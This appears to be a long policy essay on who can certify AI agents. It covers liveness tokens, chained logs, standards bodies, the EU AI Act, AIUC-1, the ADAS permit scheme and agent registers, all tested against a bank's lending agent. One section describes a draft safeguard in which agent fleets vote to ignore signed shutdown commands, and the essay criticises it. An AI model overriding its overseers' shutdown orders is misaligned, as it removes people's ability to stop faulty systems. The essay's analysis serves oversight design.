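| T1 | Coding assistants | Queued, about 5 seconds | Every hour |
| T2 | Trading bots, vehicles | Queued, about 1 second | Every 5 minutes |
| T3 | Critical infrastructure, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Action waits for a reply, about 100 milliseconds | Continuous |
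| T4 | Weaponised systems, export-controlled AGI | A person decides | Real time |

At each check-in, the authority examines the agent's state and returns a "liveness token", a signed approval that soon expires. An agent that receives no new token loses its standing, whereas a verifier using a revocation list assumes that a certificate is still good until it receives a revocation notice.

The drawback is dependence on the authority. The bank's agent would probably fall into T2 and so check in 288 times a day. In case of interruptions, the draft lets T2 agents work offline for an hour on stored approvals. If the authority withdrew its approval at the start of that hour, an agent that handles 250 applications every 24 hours would still decide about ten before the hour ended.

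The regional authorities check each other's logs every hour, and high-risk approvals need the agreement of at least two regions. The authorities publish a list of quarantined agents every 15 minutes, and cloud and internet providers are supposed to refuse those agents service. Operators can appeal to an independent review board, a protection that DigiNotar did not have. The draft does not say who would appoint the authorities or hold the root key, so it leaves open who would control the trust list, the question that caused the dispute over eIDAS.

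### When agents can overrule the authority

For the two highest tiers, the draft includes a safeguard against a hacked or malicious authority. If a fleet of agents receives a validly signed command that its internal policy classifies as anomalous, such as an order to shut down a hospital, the agents vote on it. If more than 75% reject the command, the fleet ignores it, enters a restricted mode and alerts a board of human reviewers. In restricted mode, agents may only communicate with the authority and carry out safe operations approved in advance.

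A stolen authority key could indeed stop essential services, and restricted mode does limit the damage if the agents are wrong, but the vote adds much less protection than it seems to. Suppose a hospital runs eight copies of the same agent, so that seven must vote to reject. All eight have the same model and policy, so a faulty update will probably affect them all in the same way. Aylward requires every vote to carry a signature from a protected key, which stops an outsider from inventing voters. But genuine agents that share a fault can still outvote the authority when people most need the off switch.

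The draft also doesn't make clear which part of the agent decides that a command is anomalous. If the AI model decides, a component that the draft treats as untrusted can block a shutdown. If the kernel applies a fixed rule, every copy reaches the same answer and the vote adds nothing. Whoever writes the rule then controls the outcome, and if the operator writes it, a company under investigation could define every shutdown order as anomalous.

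Ruan (2026) argues in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that no agent should write its own rules, carry them out and judge the result. By that principle, an agent should not judge orders addressed to itself. The draft already has a better safeguard, because a fleet-wide shutdown requires signatures from several regions. An agent that receives a suspicious order could enter restricted mode at once and ask another region or the human board to confirm it. If nobody cancelled the order within a fixed time, the agent would shut down. This would protect the hospital from a single stolen key and leave the decision with people.

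### Chained logs and the events they miss

After signing Tuesday's log, the bank can still write a different log later and sign that too. Chained logs make this harder. In AIGA, the kernel signs every entry, and each entry includes the digest of the previous one. If someone changes entry 57, its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. Updating entry 58 to match breaks the link to entry 59, and so on to the end of the log.

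Someone who holds the signing key can still rebuild the chain from entry 57 onwards, and an outsider can detect this only by having kept an earlier digest. The regional authorities therefore exchange a Merkle root, a single digest that summarises their whole log. Software produces it by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one value is left. The owner of a log with 1,000 entries can prove that it includes a particular entry by supplying about ten digests. With an hourly exchange, anyone who wants to rewrite an entry undetected has less than an hour to do it.

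Like a plain signature, a chain does not cover an application that the agent dropped before it reached the logging software. Sequence numbers reveal a gap in the middle of the chain but not missing entries at the end, so the bank could delete Tuesday's last twelve entries and present a shorter chain that passes every check. Hardware protection does not solve these problems. For agents in the top tiers, AIGA describes a report with "hardware-level proof" that it is an honest account of the agent's reasoning. The hardware can show which software produced the report, but not whether the report is true.

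Browsers partly solve the problem of missing log entries for website certificates by rejecting any certificate that the issuer hasn't put in the public log. The bank's payment system could similarly refuse to pay out a loan without proof that the approval is in the log. Loan refusals are harder to check because no money moves. Refusal letters could carry a log reference for customers to check, but if the agent loses an application, no letter is sent. To find lost applications, the supervisor would need to compare the number in the log with a separate count, taken from the website before applications reach the agent.

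### Recomputing the result instead of trusting a signer

If a verifier has the rule and the data, it can work out the answer for itself. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) builds a protocol for AI agents on this idea. The protocol is meant for marketplaces and consortia whose members want to check that the operator is applying the published admission rules, without having to trust the operator. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, operates the system.

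Part of the system resembles the bank's case. A file sets limits on what an agent may do, such as which addresses it may contact, how large a transaction it may make and how many actions it may take per hour. The system checks each proposed action against the file and signs a verdict, and anyone with the same file and action can repeat the check.

The more ambitious part decides when the shared evidence should carry weight across a whole network. Kroehl first rejects having a person, a single blockchain or a single company certify this, because each can fail or come under pressure. Replacing them with a condition such as "enough independent operators have joined" only moves the problem, since someone must count the operators and could miscount. The protocol therefore publishes the data, and any verifier can test five conditions, all of which must hold:

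- At least 31 days have passed since the publication of the data, and no qualified participant has vetoed the result.
- At least 101 operators have joined and passed a filter for fake identities.
- They fall into at least four independent clusters.
- No operator has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33%.

Software groups operators into clusters by who endorses them, joining two operators if their endorsers overlap by 80% or more. If 101 operators of equal weight fall into clusters of 30, 30, 30 and 11, the largest cluster has 29.7% of the weight and the test passes. If one company invents 40 of the 101 operators, with nearly identical endorsers, those 40 form a single cluster with 39.6% and the test fails.

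These thresholds are targets for a live network. A test network uses lower ones, such as 11 operators, to show that the calculation works. The registry still holds only dozens of agents, and Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tried the filters against determined attackers. For now the design relies on verifiers who have signed data-protection contracts, because the method for letting others check the result without seeing private data is unfinished.

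Recomputing also doesn't show that the published data is true. The five conditions use trust scores and fake-identity checks from a registry that one organisation runs. If that organisation leaves out operators it dislikes, every verifier will reach the same wrong answer. Someone also chose 101 and 33%, and recomputing doesn't show that they are the right numbers.

For the bank, this approach works best for the resource limit. The supervisor could add up the day's approved loans and compare the total with the 200,000-euro limit, without relying on the bank's statement that it complied. It could also check that every refusal has a reviewer's name. It could not confirm by recomputation that the reviewer read the file, and running the agent again might not help, because a language model can give a different answer the second time. The supervisor would also need to get the loan amounts from a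 source other than the agent's log, preferably the payment system, which records how much money left the bank.

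## Standards bodies as certifiers

Most standards bodies write requirements but don't sign statements about individual companies, so a verifier usually has no signature from them to accept. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together and publish the text. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that ISO doesn't inspect companies or award certificates.

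Private certification bodies certify companies against standards, after an accreditation body has examined the certifiers. For example, Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, accredited Bureau Veritas, which audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and certifies them (Bureau Veritas, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026). If these certificates were signed files, they would carry Bureau Veritas's signature, and a verifier would have to trace it back to Accredia.

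The separation is weaker at national level. BSI, the UK's national standards body, helps write standards and sells them. In January 2026, according to CEPA, BSI also became the first certifier that the UK's accreditation service approved for ISO/IEC 42001.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates.

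If the bank held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an outside auditor would have found that somebody was responsible for the lending agent and that the bank had assessed its risks and had procedures for dealing with faults. The certificate wouldn't guarantee the agent's decisions, encoded rules or logs. CEPA likewise notes that certification doesn't guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Claude. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* tells customers only that a third party has confirmed the company is "taking proactive steps" to manage risks.

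A certificate also has a scope, and large technology companies have certified only parts of their AI operations. The bank could certify its fraud-detection department and leave out lending. A machine-readable certificate should therefore list the systems it covers, so software can check whether the lending agent is one of them.

Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* (2026) that members of the committee writing Europe's AI standards judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the EU's AI Act. The standard covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. The standard also treats risk as a threat to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the bank wrongly refuses an 8,000-euro loan, it might lose a few hundred euros in interest, but the applicant might lose the car they need for work.

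### What certifiers must do under ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, with requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). Many of ISO/IEC 42006's clauses appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to examine certifiers.

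Several clauses protect independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It may teach public courses if it gives only generic information. Under the general standard, staff who have advised a client normally have to wait two years before auditing it.

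Other requirements concern competence. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, though the team may divide up the technical knowledge of the activity under audit. Together its members must know all the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. If the bank had received a series of complaints from people wrongly refused loans, the auditors should be able to find the faulty procedure. The people who review the audit report and decide on the certificate need the same knowledge.

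The certifier must also have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers damage from organisational failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001. It is expressly not product liability cover under the standard, and isn't designed for a claim that the lending agent itself harmed someone.

ISO says that certifiers can also use ISO/IEC 42006 within wider schemes for certifying products, but such a scheme would need its own requirements for lending agents.

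### How a European standard gains legal effect

In the EU, a standard can help a company show that it has obeyed the law. The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it covers the bank's agent. It requires, for example, that people can oversee such systems, but leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These come into being in four steps:

1. The European Commission sends a standardisation request to the recognised European standards bodies. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
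2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. More than 1,000 experts take part, but since a change in the law in 2022 only national standards bodies may decide on the text.
3. The Commission checks whether each finished standard reflects the law and the request.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After that publication, the law presumes that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers. The law firm CMS explains that this presumption of conformity is rebuttable and that authorities can still ask questions. A provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

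CEN and CENELEC do not sign anything about the bank in this process. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in some cases after a check by a notified body, an assessor designated by a government. The Commission's reference to the standard is the closest thing to official approval of it, because it shows that an authority has compared the text with the law. A machine-readable version published separately wouldn't gain the presumption of conformity merely because its software matched the standard's wording.

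Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, and no suitable standard is in the Official Journal or likely to be there soon. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them when it publishes a reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

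### Late standards and the move to December 2027

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so the committee began work while legislators were still changing the law. The Commission amended its request in 2025. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, the standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October the bodies asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

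CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, on quality management, in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published the reference on 14 October, 41 months after the first request. It was the first standard under the Act to have its reference published, so the other nine areas, including human oversight, still had no harmonised standard of their own in mid-October.

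Sources describe the scope of the presumption differently. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) presents the standard as a way to meet Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but the European Commission's amended request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself. CMS says that an annex to each standard sets out the exact scope, so a provider should read it before relying on the presumption. The standard would be less useful to the bank than to a software company, because Article 17 treats banks as meeting most of the quality management duty if they follow the governance rules in EU financial law.

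The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission first proposed that they apply only once standards and other support were available. A slow committee would then have been able to delay the law. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The bank's agent is a listed use, so its duties start sixteen months later than planned.

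The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change partly because standards were late, but its preamble also lists delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Finishing the standards on time would not have prevented those delays.

Mondaq reports that the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in service on the relevant date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Because of the postponement, the bank might avoid the high-risk duties for years if it launched its agent in November 2027 and left the design unchanged.

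Because the dates are fixed, the duties could also begin before the standards are ready. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance for that case. Guidance can explain what the Commission expects, but unlike common specifications, it gives no presumption of conformity.

### How far the Commission has intervened

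Once the standards bodies accept a request, the Commission is formally not supposed to interfere with the content of the standards until it assesses them. Hennessy and Mügge studied more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people off the record to find out what happened with the AI standards. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that it was involved "much more than usual". Members of JTC 21 told the researchers that officials had weighed in on drafts that conflicted with the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this claim with caution, because the meetings are confidential and few people would discuss them.

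In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission says that seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but they have no vote and don't draft the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed and commented on all the drafts. The Commission has also decided to assess the finished AI standards with its own staff, a task it usually gives to outside consultants.

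In practice, commenting on a standard can be close to drafting it. The committee still does the writing, but it has good reason to accept comments from the department that will later decide whether the standard gets legal effect, and it knows which wording the department is likely to reject.

The evidence is weaker on the fast-track group of October 2025. Hennessy and Mügge call the measure unprecedented and say the Commission went well beyond its role if it pressed for it. They do not establish that the Commission did so, and their interviews had ended in March 2025. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted their institutional partners and the recognised civil-society organisations. Some national standards bodies objected to the change.

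Hennessy and Mügge warn that open interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. Closer involvement by the Commission would help verifiers, though, because its reference to a standard means more if its officials understand the text.

### AIUC-1, a private standard for agents

Some standards for AI agents come from private companies with no such public oversight. One is AIUC-1, written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that launched publicly in 2025, with advice from outside technical and legal experts. AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents. Independent audit firms, beginning with Schellman, carry out the audits and sign the reports.

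AIUC-1 is closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to what the bank's customers care about, because it applies to a particular agent and includes technical tests of that agent's behaviour. An audit firm could vouch for the test results, but AIUC is responsible for the claim that the tests are the right ones. No national bodies vote on the standard, and following it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

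The link with insurance gives the company a reason to set useful requirements, since a lax standard would increase claims. But insurers mainly look at losses that someone can claim for. An agent that leaks customer data could produce a large claim, whereas one that wrongly refuses a few hundred loans might produce none, because most of the applicants would never find out. A standard based only on insurance losses would miss the same harms as the bank's euro limit. Legislators would still have to ensure that the requirements protect people who don't claim.

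### Whether standards bodies should settle these questions

The best argument for standards bodies is their expertise. A committee knows which interpretations of its standard it considered and why it rejected some. That makes it a good certifier of a machine-readable version of that standard, but not of the bank's log or resource limit.

Just Security argues that without standards, a provider's own documents become the working definition of compliance, which regulators and courts later use to judge that provider. It cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard defined an acceptable error rate or adequate human review. A standard might not have stopped the officials, but outsiders could have judged them against it.

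Businesses also want one set of requirements across borders. The International Chamber of Commerce argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that shared standards reduce costs even where laws differ and help smaller companies enter markets. Reuse would matter even more for machine-readable rules, because fifty banks could load one encoding that a committee had tested instead of each writing its own.

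AI companies do not yet have a single set of standards to follow. CEPA expects many to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. BSI reduces the burden somewhat by mapping the EU AI Act's obligations to an existing ISO/IEC 42001 system.

Critics object that industry has too much influence over the result. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission had already replied in August 2025 that it held no documents showing them. Unless the affiliations are published, outsiders can't check the claim and the standards bodies can't easily refute it. The Ombudsman took up the issue in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026),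 issued on 27 November.

The standards bodies can point to some safeguards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Recognised groups such as ANEC have a right to join European committees. International committees don't guarantee this, and Hennessy and Mügge note that some ISO and IEC committees have refused the European trade union confederation and a small-business group. This matters in Europe too, because CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards.

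Even a balanced committee would face the objection that some technical choices are value judgements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) asks whether the "representativeness" of a dataset is a mathematical, legal or moral question. It also suggests a reply from medicine, where standards involve difficult value judgements but courts and regulators can still hold a doctor responsible. Similarly, a bank that follows a standard could still lose a discrimination case.

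That reply works better for serious failures than for ordinary choices. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. If a committee let one employee review 900 refusals an hour, the Commission could reject the standard for inadequate oversight. The committee would probably still choose between 10 and 20 an hour, although that choice affects how carefully someone reads each file.

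Committees can avoid such choices by leaving them open. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes one European draft that offered only "example metrics" for trustworthiness. An encoding of a standard like that would leave the thresholds blank for the bank to fill in. The committee would then certify the structure of the rule but not its numbers, so the file would have to mark which values came from the bank.

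The slowness of standards bodies is a harder objection to answer. ICC admits that standard-setting often lags behind AI, though it argues that standards can adapt faster than regulation. That may be true of a revision planned years ahead, but a faulty encoding can let bad decisions through every day until someone corrects it. A standards body that signs encodings would need a small technical team with authority to withdraw a faulty version at once, while the full committee kept control over the encoding's meaning.

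Standards bodies also charge for their texts. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros. Standards often refer to other standards that readers must also buy. Sales help fund the work, but the prices put the texts out of reach of many of the people the standards affect. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had been wrong to refuse two campaign groups access to four harmonised standards, because there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

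Charging for a machine-readable rule would cause more trouble than charging for a book, because a supervisor's software needs the rule to check a bank's decisions, and a refused applicant's lawyer needs it to contest the refusal. A standards body could publish the encoding and its tests free of charge and sell the commentary.

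## Regulators as certifiers

Regulators, unlike standards bodies, can make a requirement binding and order a company to stop using a system. A supervisor that signed a file about the bank's lending agent could back its signature with fines or a ban, but the signature's value would still depend on which file it signed.

### Four things a regulator could sign

| File | What the regulator vouches for | When it must sign again |
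|---|---|---|
| Official encoding | The code means the same as the rule | When the rule changes or someone finds a mistake |
| Thresholds | These numbers are good enough for this use | When the regulator changes a number |
| Permit for one system | This system meets the thresholds | Whenever the system changes |
| List of accepted certifiers | These private bodies are competent | When a certifier joins or loses its standing |

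None of these files vouches for Tuesday's log, which only somebody with access to the bank's systems can check.

Regulators are well placed to sign encodings of rules they wrote. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the New South Wales Department of Customer Service turned a 2020 regulation on community gaming into code, and the state's consumer regulator built a compliance tool on it. Most such projects are still pilots and focus on rules with clear conditions, such as eligibility for benefits. Australia also offers a free interface that returns national legislation as it stood on a chosen date, which would help a signer avoid encoding an expired provision.

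Permits take the most work. Suppose a country has 400 lenders, each lender changes its agent four times a year, and checking one version takes ten working days. The regulator would need 16,000 working days a year, or about 73 full-time assessors, for lending alone. It would need a much smaller staff to approve a dozen certifiers, although the certifiers would then need the assessors.

### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score

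*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable permit for AI systems. Aircraft need airworthiness certificates and medicines need approval, but existing AI laws and audits produce no single file stating that a particular system may operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) is meant to provide that file.

The scheme assesses a deployment, which consists of the model, its data, the actions it can take, the human oversight, the shutdown controls and the intended use. The same model could therefore get a permit to draft the bank's letters and fail to get one for deciding loans. The process has five steps:

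1. The operator submits evidence, such as test results, data records and monitoring plans. Software computes a digest of each file.
2. The system checks that all the required types of evidence are there. If any are missing, it denies the permit or passes the case to a person.
3. It calculates five scores from 0 to 100, each with a confidence interval, for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability.
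4. It compares each score with the threshold that the jurisdiction has set for that use. The result is approval, approval with conditions, or denial.
5. If the deployment passes, the system issues a signed certificate with the permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date and a digest of the full audit file.

The issuer can revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurs, the evidence turns out to be wrong, the system changes beyond its approved scope, or regulators change the thresholds. A public log records each revocation.

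Saparning's text makes clear that each of an agent's five scores must reach its own threshold for approval, so an agent with excellent lending results still fails if its logs are poor. The paper writes this rule as min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, where the letters are the scores and τ stands for the thresholds, although read literally the formula compares only the lowest score with all five thresholds. Policies for low-risk office uses may use a weighted average of the scores instead of separate thresholds.

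A more serious problem is that the definitions make a higher score mean more harm. Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and externality as the size of the effects on third parties, so the rule would approve only systems with high enough scores for harm. The scheme works only if 100 is the best score on every dimension, as the example below assumes.

### Applying the score to the bank

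Saparning gives no numerical thresholds, so all the figures here are invented.

| Dimension | What it covers at the bank | Score (interval) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Loans that customers cannot repay | 84 (80–88) | 75 |
| Alignment | Whether the agent follows the lending policy | 88 (84–92) | 80 |
| Externality | Unequal treatment of groups of applicants | 76 (69–83) | 70 |
| Control | Whether staff can reverse decisions and stop the agent | 91 (87–95) | 85 |
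| Auditability | Completeness of the log | 93 (90–96) | 85 |

Every score reaches its threshold, so the bank gets its certificate. ADAS has a stricter rule for deployments that involve human safety, critical infrastructure or national security, where the lower end of each interval must also reach the threshold. The externality interval starts at 69, one point below its threshold, so the same agent with the same evidence would fail if the regulator counted consumer credit as critical infrastructure.

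The bank could then pass without changing the agent. The width of a confidence interval usually shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so four times as many cases would cut the margin from 7 points to 3.5. If the score stayed at 76, the interval would start at 72.5. This is sensible because the stricter rule is meant to reward better evidence.

The externality score is harder to defend. Suppose the agent approves 60% of men and 51% of women. The ratio is 0.85, for a score of 85. Suppose independent reviewers also check a sample and find that the agent refused 10% of the men who could have repaid and 15% of the women who could have. That ratio is 0.67, for a score of 67. The table shows 76 because the tester averaged the two scores. With a threshold of 70, the agent passes on approval rates and on the average but fails on wrongful refusals.

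Whoever chooses the measure largely decides whether the bank gets its permit, and the choice of threshold matters just as much. On the measure of wrongful refusals, a threshold of 70 would let the agent wrongly turn down women up to 1.43 times as often as men. Few legislators would want to vote for a rule that said so, but a regulator that signed off on the number 70 would have approved the same thing. Saparning presupposes both "standardised test suites" for all five dimensions and thresholds that reflect each jurisdiction's tolerance of risk. Putting those in place is harder for a regulator than signing the certificate.

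The certificate also proves less than Saparning suggests when he says that a mismatched digest will expose a fake audit. A mismatch shows only that somebody altered the report after submission, so a report that was false from the start would go undetected. The certificate is also supposed to state its own revocation status, but a file signed in March cannot show that the certificate was revoked in May.

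It isn't clear that a regulator would be the signer. Saparning presents ADAS as a tool for regulators but also describes it as a strategic advantage for whoever controls it, and lists "regulatory lock-in" among the benefits. His example is Boeing, which he says "controls certification workflows with the FAA", the US aviation regulator. If a company wrote the scoring software and a ministry signed the results, the ministry would be vouching for scores it might be unable to calculate itself.

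### A register of who answers for an agent

A regulator could take on the more modest task of signing a register that links each AI agent to a legally responsible person or company. Such a register is the central public record in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), the subject of *Law at the Speed of AI*.

The bank would register its lending agent and attach a mandate, written partly in ordinary language and partly in code, that sets out what the agent may do. Software called a legal interlock would check each significant action against the mandate before the agent acted. Like a Policy Card, the interlock could allow, deny or escalate the action. It could also forward the action to the control plane, the server that holds the mandate and can revoke the agent's authority. The interlock would deny a loan over the 200,000-euro limit.

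The public register would contain only an identifier for the agent and a record of events such as registration and changes of ownership. It would not publish the mandate or the owner's name, though the registrar would know the name and the agent would disclose it to those it dealt with. A registrar's signature would therefore show that somebody is responsible for the agent, but not whether the agent is fair or the limit is sensible, so the registrar would not need scores or thresholds.

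Governments could fund and run the register themselves, or set standards and accredit an independent body to run it. Either way, the registrar should be independent of every company that builds or uses AI agents, so that the state does not have to rely on vendors' claims about their own products. The registrar should also owe duties of independence, accuracy and confidentiality to a court or regulator. The precedents are company registers and land registers, which people rely on without knowing much about the officials who keep them.

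The proposal leaves open whether the registrar must also be independent of the organisations that run the control planes, or whether one organisation could do both jobs with separate staff and keys. Full separation seems safer. One organisation doing both would hold the records of who is responsible for an agent and what the agent was allowed to do, and after a scandal it could alter both to match.

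Even a state-run register would depend at first on Nooriam, the private company that developed the protocols and is currently responsible for specifying, testing and certifying them. An independent standards body could take over later.

The EU already has a simpler register, a database in which a provider must enter itself and any listed high-risk system before putting the system on the market. Unlike that database, AULA would control what a system does after registration, but it hasn't yet been shown to reduce harm. Simulations are under way, and the benefit will depend on how many agents people register. AULA would also do little for the bank's refused applicants, because an applicant has no contract for the interlock to enforce. The ordinary courts would still handle harm to outsiders.

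### What governments did in 2026

The European Commission can now inspect the general-purpose models that agents like the bank's run on, but it does not approve them in advance. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August its AI Office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that it can also order a provider to withdraw a model.

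The AI Office used these powers for the first time on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

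If the bank built its agent on another company's model, the AI Office would oversee the model and a national authority would oversee the agent. Neither authority gives the bank a signed permit that its customers' software could check.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asks leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests. *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (Reuters, 2026) reports that agencies get up to 30 days for the tests before a developer releases the model outside government. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified testing process to decide which models the scheme covers. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

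Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued later that month that the order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" anyway. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies. Nobody, including the administration, could say what a developer had to do to get a model approved. The essay carries a notice that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests a tie to a company that stood to gain from quicker releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly welcomed the order. Press reports confirm the order and its terms, but the account of the two restrictions comes from Ball.

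Such tests may be worth keeping secret because published questions would help developers train a model to pass, and might show attackers which abilities to look for. But if the bank's supervisor kept its thresholds secret, the bank would learn only that it had failed, not whether its score of 76 was one point short or twenty.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities, which publish lists of the services that have completed the process. The filing is not officially a licence, but it works much like one because providers normally wait for acceptance before opening a service to the public.

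China also publishes numerical thresholds, in a 2024 document from its national cybersecurity standards committee. A service should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. It should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The provider may run the tests itself or hire someone else to run them. These thresholds are clear enough for software to check, but many of the questions concern political content. The rules would probably not cover the bank's agent, which decides loans and publishes nothing.

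### Democratic authority and legal force

The best argument for regulators is that they answer to voters and courts, so they should set thresholds such as how many creditworthy women a bank may wrongly refuse for each creditworthy man it wrongly refuses. A regulator can consult the public, give reasons and face a legal challenge. A standards committee or an audit firm can calculate the ratio, but has no more right than anyone else to decide which ratio is acceptable. The argument is much weaker when the threshold is secret, as under the US order, because voters cannot object to a number they have never seen.

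A regulator's decision also has legal force, so a lender that ignores it breaks the law, whereas a lender that ignores the revocation of a private certificate loses only the certificate. Lenders may also like having a permit, because it is evidence in their favour if a refused applicant sues. Saparning counts such proof of reasonable care as an advantage of ADAS, but it could leave the applicant worse off. Legislators could deal with this by stating that a permit shows only that the system met the thresholds on a certain date and does not settle individual claims.

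### Expertise, delay and political pressure

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work. National authorities were further behind. 高 notes that by March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. In the US, Ball reports that officials dismissed the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days of hiring him, and that much of the centre's staff had been ordered to stop work.

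Regulators need fewer engineers than the companies they supervise, because they can demand documents and tell developers to run tests. The number they need also depends on the task. A small team could set lending thresholds and review them once a year, but it could not examine 1,600 versions of lending agents. That is a good reason for regulators to sign thresholds and lists of certifiers, and to reserve individual permits for the few systems that could do the most damage.

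Delay also does harm. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting matters, and that they learn how to make a model safe partly by watching people use it. For the bank, delay would do the most harm after it found a fault. If the agent handles 250 applications a day and a corrected version waits 30 days for approval, the bank must either stop using the agent or process 7,500 applications with software it knows is faulty. A permit could let the bank install urgent corrections at once and have the regulator check them afterwards. For new systems, the regulator could allow the agent to decide 5% of applications while the assessment continues, which would also give developers the experience Ball describes.

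AI regulation has already come under political pressure in both the US and Europe. Trump planned to sign the US order on 21 May but called it off that day. Lennett reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had campaigned against it overnight, while Trump said that he did not want to weaken the US position against China. The government had also announced in May that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit models for testing, but the details later disappeared from its website. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the EU fined Google 890 million euros under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Civil-society groups and researchers nevertheless urged the Commission to use its AI powers with confidence.

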